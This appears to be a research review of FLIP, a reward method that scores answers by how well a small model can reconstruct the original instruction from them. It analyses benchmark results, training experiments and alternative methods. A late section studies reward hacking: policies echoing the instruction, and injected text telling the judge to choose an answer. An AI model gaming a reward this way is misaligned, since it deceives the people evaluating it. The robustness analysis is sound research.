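The prompt asks the model to reconstruct the single instruction most likely to have produced the answer, including any format or constraints. The model writes a brief explanation and then its guess. If the instruction combines a user's question with a system prompt (a developer's standing directions), the model is given the question and guesses only the system prompt. In a longer conversation, it is also given the earlier turns.

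The program puts both instructions in lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and counts the words they share. Precision is the share of the guess's words that appear in the original, and recall is the share of the original's words that appear in the guess. The reward is their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the guess + words in the original)

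Suppose the instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution", which has six words, not counting "the". A good answer might lead the model to guess "List the main causes of the French Revolution". This guess also has six words and shares five with the instruction, so the reward is 10/12, or 0.83. An answer about daily life at the time might lead to "Describe life in Paris during the French Revolution", which has seven words and shares two, so the reward is 4/13, or 0.31.

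FLIP gives each answer its own score, as pointwise rating does, so it has no position bias and can't produce cycles. It also takes one call per answer, with a slightly shorter prompt because the prompt omits the instruction.

### The assumptions behind the score

Let x be the instruction, y the answer, x′ the guess and r the reward. The probability of a particular guess and reward is:

p(r, x′ | x, y) = p(x′ | x, y) × p(r | x, x′, y)

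FLIP's design simplifies both factors. The model doesn't see x when it guesses, and the program doesn't see y when it compares the instructions. Adding up over all possible guesses then gives:

p(r | x, y) = sum over all x′ of p(x′ | y) × p(r | x, x′)

The F1 score is fixed once both instructions are known, so the expected reward is the average F1 score of all the guesses the model might make, weighted by their probabilities. FLIP uses the score of a single guess instead. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that a detailed answer makes one guess far more likely than the others, and that small changes to that guess barely affect the score.

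Neither always holds. If the model makes the first French Revolution guess 60% of the time and the second 40% for the same answer, the expected reward is 0.62, but each run returns 0.83 or 0.31. Replacing "causes" with "reasons" in the better guess lowers its score from 0.83 to 0.67, although the meaning hardly changes. Much of this variation cancels out over a whole benchmark, and the standard deviation of FLIP's accuracy between runs was only 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points. For individual answers, a developer could sample several guesses and average their scores, though this would take more calls.

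### What an answer reveals about its instruction

The argument for FLIP is that a model can infer the instruction from a good answer, that small models generate text better than they judge it, and that word overlap measures how closely the inferred instruction matches the original.

Even a wrong answer can be enough to identify its instruction. The instruction "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue" has eight words, not counting "the". The guesses in this table are invented but plausible.

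| Answer | Guess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct and two sentences long | Briefly explain why the sky is blue | 0.71 |
| B, correct but seven sentences long | Explain why the sky is blue | 0.77 |
| C, two sentences that credit the oceans | Briefly explain why the sky is blue | 0.71 |
| D, a paragraph about red sunsets | Describe a red sunset | 0.00 |

FLIP correctly puts D last. But A ties with C because both answer the same question, even though C gets the physics wrong. B beats both because the instructions inferred from A and C include the word "briefly", which reflects their length but isn't in the original instruction.

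FLIP can catch a factual error when the error makes the answer look like a response to a different question. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that names pandas as the animal that symbolises the United States, which may lead the model to guess a question about China. In another example, the instruction asked for 20 animated films from the 1990s. A list that included films from the 2000s led the model to guess a question about films released between 1991 and 2005. The list received a reward of 0.186, compared with 0.381 for a correct list.

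Their mathematics example is similar. The instruction asks how many protons would release a given amount of energy, with the number written as a multiple of 10⁹. The rejected answer gets the number right but writes it in another form. FLIP gives it the lower reward, 0.375 against 0.419, but this doesn't show that FLIP can detect a calculation error.

### Whether small models generate better than they judge

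Wang and colleagues attribute FLIP's success to the validation–generation gap, the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it checks them. They suggest that the gap favours generation more in small models than in large ones, citing two studies from 2023.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, had models answer questions and then check their own answers. ChatGPT, for example, answered "what is 7+8" with 15 but then called "7+8=15" false. To stop a model from scoring well by approving everything, the researchers had it write both correct and incorrect answers, or shuffled the answer options. Across their tasks, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9%. Guessing would give about 50%.

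These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether generating or checking is the weaker skill. Larger models weren't always more consistent. GPT-3.5, at 79.1%, was more consistent than GPT-4, and Alpaca-7B was more consistent than Alpaca-30B on one of the two tasks they shared. Li and colleagues also measured the two skills separately. In one arithmetic task, Alpaca-30B had to change one number in an equation to reach a target. It succeeded 44.1% of the time but checked proposed solutions with 97.0% accuracy. Guessing would get half the checks right, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think generation was easier.

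The other study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023), compares models with people to test the hypothesis that a model that writes as well as a person will understand less than that person would. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched or beat people at writing answers but did worse at choosing the right answer from a list. Both models did so on seven. GPT-4's choices also depended heavily on the alternatives. It picked the correct summary of an article every time when the others were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The language experiments included no small models, and a model that is worse than people at choosing answers may still be better at choosing them than at writing them.

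More recent evidence suggests the opposite for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models with 3B to 14B parameters on paraphrases of them. All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, and one 3.8B model still had this gap at the end of training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

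Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found results closer to what Wang's team expected. On two benchmarks, Qwen models were about as accurate at checking answers as at producing them, and the smaller models were worse at checking. However, the checking test was strict, because a model had to accept the correct option and reject all the others, each in a separate call. With ten options, a model that judged each one correctly 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the questions.

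The direction of the gap therefore depends on the task. In JudgeBench, GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and the reverse was true for coding. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap differently, as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, minus the share for which the selection method picks a correct one. This measures how often best-of-N selection misses a correct answer that was available. It can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether generation or verification is stronger.

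FLIP may not need small models to be better at generation in general. The prompt contains the answer, so guessing the instruction is closer to summarising a text than to recalling a fact or solving a problem. Chandak and colleagues found that a small model can check an answer well when it has something to compare it with. On a mathematics test, a 1.7B Qwen model that compared answers with a reference scored 0.97 out of 1 for agreement with the correct grades. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without a reference. FLIP also turns evaluation into a comparison with a known text, the original instruction.

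### Whether word overlap tracks the match

Word overlap misses synonyms, so a measure of meaning might work better. Wang and colleagues tested alternatives, using four small Qwen3 models to guess the instruction from the response.

| Comparison method | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context | 36.1% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
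| Similarity score from Qwen3 32B | 31.8% |
| Similarity of whole-text embeddings | 27.7% |
| Similarity score from the guessing model itself | 21.0% |

The researchers suggest that exact words matter because instructions are short. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, but an answer about the wrong city is useless. The language models' low scores may partly reflect ties, since models often give similar items the same rating and the test counted ties as errors. F1 has only a small lead over BERTScore, and the researchers chose F1 on the same benchmark they used for their main results.

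Word overlap can also favor the better response for a poor reason. One RewardBench 2 prompt is a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The instruction guessed from a good answer was about a balanced analysis of the decision, and the one guessed from an off-topic answer was about changes in American public opinion. The first guess received a reward of 0.341 and the second 0.318. Both share seven words with the original question, including "of", "in" and "and", and the first scored higher only because it was three words shorter.

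### The test on thirteen small models

Wang and colleagues compared FLIP with the three judging formats on RewardBench 2, using 13 models from five families, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They excluded the Safety and Ties domains, leaving 1,313 prompts. Guessing would score 25%. All figures below are averages over the 13 models.

| Method | Accuracy | Prompts with valid output | Accuracy on valid output |
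|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | 17.3% | 78.6% | 26.6% |
| Listwise ranking | 21.0% | 69.1% | 34.3% |
| Pairwise ranking | 19.7% | 64.5% | 32.9% |
| FLIP | 34.5% | 76.6% | 40.2% |

The often-quoted 79.6% improvement is the average of FLIP's relative gains over the three formats. Its absolute lead over them is 13.5 to 17.2 percentage points.

All three formats scored below chance because the researchers counted unreadable outputs as errors and gave no partial credit for ties. They also limited each output, including the explanation, to 512 tokens, which could be tight for a listwise judge that discusses four answers. A pairwise result was valid only if the program could read the verdict on every pair and the verdicts produced a single winner. The 1B OLMo2 model scored 1.7% in this format.

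Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an unreadable verdict is useless in practice and that many invalid outputs came from judges that couldn't decide. The rule gives a fair measure of how the prompts worked as written, but a less reliable measure of what small judges can do, because a developer could raise the token limit, retry failed calls or restrict the output format.

Even the figures for valid outputs seem to count tied scores as errors. Mistral 7B gave valid pointwise ratings for 97.7% of prompts, yet its accuracy on them was 8.5%, far below chance. Frequent ties are the most plausible explanation. FLIP is less likely to produce ties because F1 scores can take many values. A pointwise judge can also break most of its ties by using expected scores, but the comparison used only written ratings.

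The result also varied by model family. Among valid outputs, the Qwen3 models scored 50.0% with listwise ranking and 49.8% with FLIP. The listwise figure covers only 43.5% of the prompts, and those prompts may have been easier than average. Still, FLIP's large overall lead for this family could come mostly from the fact that it produces usable output more often.

### Why FLIP does well on Focus

FLIP's lead also depends on the type of prompt. In this table, "best format" means whichever of the three judging formats scored highest in that column.

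| Domain | FLIP | Best format | FLIP, valid output | Best format, valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6% | 27.3% | 61.3% | 40.8% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 20.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 23.3% | 18.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| Math | 27.2% | 21.2% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

To build the Focus domain, Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly alter real users' prompts, then used answers to the altered prompts as wrong answers to the originals. For the atomic bomb question, the three wrong answers cover the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. Each is a reasonable answer to a different question, which is the kind of fault FLIP detects.

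Across the other three domains, FLIP averages 26.1%, about the same as guessing. It still beats the judges there when ties and unreadable outputs count as errors, but among valid outputs it leads by at most 2.2 points and is slightly behind on Precise Instruction Following. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that small models can find off-topic answers with FLIP, but little evidence that FLIP helps them find factual errors, broken constraints or wrong calculations.

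A majority vote among FLIP and the three judging formats scored 20.4%, worse than FLIP alone, because the three unreliable judges could outvote the more accurate method.

### Selecting answers and training a policy

The best-of-N experiments don't depend on how the benchmark counts invalid outputs. Versions of Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 1,200 prompts, 300 from each of four test sets. FLIP and the judging formats then used five OLMo2 and Llama 3 models to select answers. The researchers also tested a simpler method that skips the guess and picks the answer whose words overlap most with the instruction.

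| Test | One answer | FLIP, best of 16 | Direct overlap, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, reward score | 2.96 | 3.80 | 3.15 |
| Human Interest, reward score | 29.99 | 31.51 | 24.71 |
| MATH, accuracy | 23.7% | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| IFEval, accuracy | 54.0% | 62.5% | 52.3% |

Overall, FLIP selected better answers than the three judging formats. Pointwise rating came second, while listwise and pairwise ranking sometimes got worse as the number of candidates grew. Direct overlap did worse than a single answer on three of the four tests, so the guessed instruction provides most of the useful information.

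The best-of-N results are more encouraging than FLIP's near-chance scores outside Focus. This may be because some of the 16 answers drift off-topic or ignore much of the instruction, which FLIP can detect, whereas the wrong answers in the other RewardBench 2 domains usually address the right question. The best-of-N results also matter because Malik and colleagues found that Focus scores correlated less with best-of-N performance than scores on most other domains did.

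Wang and colleagues trained a 7B OLMo3 policy with GRPO on 12,000 prompts from real conversations, using eight answers per prompt. Before training, the policy averaged 62.3 on five tests of reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction following. The next table compares the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 with the average scores of the policies trained with them.

| Reward model | Accuracy, pointwise | Accuracy, FLIP | Policy, pointwise | Policy, FLIP |
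|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.0% | 35.5% | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.9% | 38.1% | 64.1 | 64.9 |

FLIP's lead of 8 to 12 points on the benchmark shrank to about one point after training. It led on all five tests with both reward models, but a difference this small could depend on the particular training run. The clearest gain was on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where the policy trained with the 1.7B model scored 81.3 using FLIP and 78.0 using pointwise ratings. The policies trained with pointwise ratings also improved, even though the 1.7B judge had scored just below chance on the benchmark.

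The experiment compares FLIP only with pointwise rating, which Wang and colleagues call the only format applicable in this setting. But GRPO always has a group of answers to compare, and other researchers have used win rates and ranks as its rewards. There were good reasons to leave out pairwise ranking, which would have needed more than three times as many judge calls, and small judges had compared answers poorly in the earlier tests. Still, the experiment can't show that FLIP trains a better policy than pairwise or listwise ranking would.

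### Larger models and trained reward models

FLIP's advantage shrinks or disappears with larger judges. Wang and colleagues tested six models with 12B to 32B parameters. FLIP beat the best judging format with both Qwen3 models, by 40.1% to 36.8% for the 14B version and 39.6% to 34.4% for the 32B version. With Gemma 3 27B, listwise ranking beat FLIP by 45.6% to 37.3%. These averages are calculated from the scores for each domain because the published table swaps the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 averages.

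Larger guessers improved FLIP mainly on Focus, where its average rose from 59.6% with the small models to 70.3%. Its average across the other three domains was 26.2%, almost the same as with the small models, so weak guesses don't seem to be the main reason for its poor results there. Even a perfect guess of the instruction won't reveal the error in a wrong answer that addresses the right question.

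On Focus, FLIP also scored slightly higher than judging with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The gains were under two points on 495 prompts, so they could be due to chance. All three models are also now old.

Trained scalar reward models do much better than FLIP at the same size. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of such models trained on 26 million preference pairs. The table compares two of them with FLIP running on Qwen3 models of equal size.

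| Method and size | Focus | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, 0.6B | 65.7% | 28.4% | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| Skywork, 0.6B | 79.5% | 58.0% | 40.0% | 71.6% |
| FLIP, 1.7B | 58.6% | 29.6% | 23.6% | 30.2% |
| Skywork, 1.7B | 88.5% | 65.7% | 44.4% | 72.7% |

The Skywork scores come from the benchmark's leaderboard, which treats ties and format failures more leniently, but this difference is too small to explain the gaps. The trained models score higher even on Focus. Small models can therefore be good reward models after enough training, and the weak results for small judges apply to general-purpose models that are only prompted to judge.

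Wang and colleagues recommend a trained reward model when one exists for the domain, and FLIP when there is no preference data or the domain keeps changing. This is reasonable, but their tests mostly cover general chat, mathematics and instruction following, where trained models are already available. Results from a specialised field that those models handle badly would strengthen the case for FLIP.

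### Refusals, short answers and echoes

FLIP can reward the wrong behaviour when a model should refuse. One RewardBench 2 prompt asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. A full guide earns a high reward because it makes the instruction easy to guess, while a brief refusal may reveal little about the request. Wang and colleagues suggest reversing the reward for such prompts. But the developer would then need to know which prompts call for a refusal, and a refusal that clearly names the request would lose reward.

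Very short answers are also a problem. "Red" could answer "Name a color of the rainbow" or many other questions, so the researchers excluded the Ties domain. They argue that developers can check such answers by exact matching. FLIP outperformed the judges on short, medium and long answers, with the largest advantage on long ones, which give the model more text from which to infer the instruction. The researchers saw no corresponding growth in answer length during GRPO training.

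If an answer is in a different language from the instruction, the instruction guessed from it may be too, and may share almost no words with the original. For these cases, Wang and colleagues recommend having a language model compare the two instructions. In their tests, however, language models were much less accurate than F1 at this comparison, at least when both instructions were in the same language.

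A policy might also raise its reward by repeating the instruction in its answer. To test such attacks, the researchers added a paraphrase of the instruction to a wrong answer and, in a separate test, added text telling the judge to choose that answer. FLIP lost some accuracy but remained more accurate than the judging formats. The researchers also checked whether the policy learned to repeat instructions during GRPO training.

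| Share of answers | Before training | After training with FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole instruction | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Repeat part of it | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Paraphrase it | 34.3% | 35.3% |

The policy therefore didn't learn to copy instructions in this run. The incentive remains, because an answer that makes its question obvious can earn a high reward without being correct. A longer run or a more capable policy might find subtler ways to earn that reward, such as starting a useless answer with a heading that closely describes the task.

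### Scoring by probability instead of a guess

An alternative to FLIP is to calculate the probability of the original instruction given the answer. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues did this in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024), using models that work from the response back to the query. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on text with the tokens reversed and used such scores to choose among a normal model's answers. *LEDOM*, a later reverse-trained model, combines the backward score with the ordinary forward one.

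Bayes' rule shows how the backward score differs from the usual one:

p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y)

For a given instruction, p(x) is the same for every answer, so the backward score depends on how much more probable the answer is with the instruction than without it. Suppose a vague reply such as "It depends" has a probability of 0.001 with the instruction and 0.0008 without it, a ratio of 1.25. A specific answer might have a probability of only one in a billion with the instruction but one in 100 trillion without it, a ratio of 100,000. The specific answer therefore gets the higher backward score, even though its forward probability is much lower.

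This score uses the probability the model gives to the real instruction, so it doesn't depend on the exact wording of one guess. A synonym in the most likely guess would do less harm, and ties would be rare. But the developer needs access to the model's token probabilities, and reverse training from scratch takes a lot of compute. FLIP needs only written output from an ordinary model. The two approaches have mostly been tested on different tasks, since Yerram's team worked on reranking answers, finding citations and documents, and filtering unsafe content, so it is unclear which would be the better reward for the same small model.

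Neither score directly checks whether an answer is true. RLPR, a 2025 method that Wang and colleagues describe, instead bases the reward on the probability that a model gives to the tokens of a reference answer. For the blue-sky prompt, the reference could say that air scatters blue light more than red. An explanation that attributes the color to the oceans should make that reference less probable than a correct explanation would, even though both explanations point to the same instruction. RLPR therefore links the reward to the correct answer, which FLIP does not, but it needs a good reference for every prompt.
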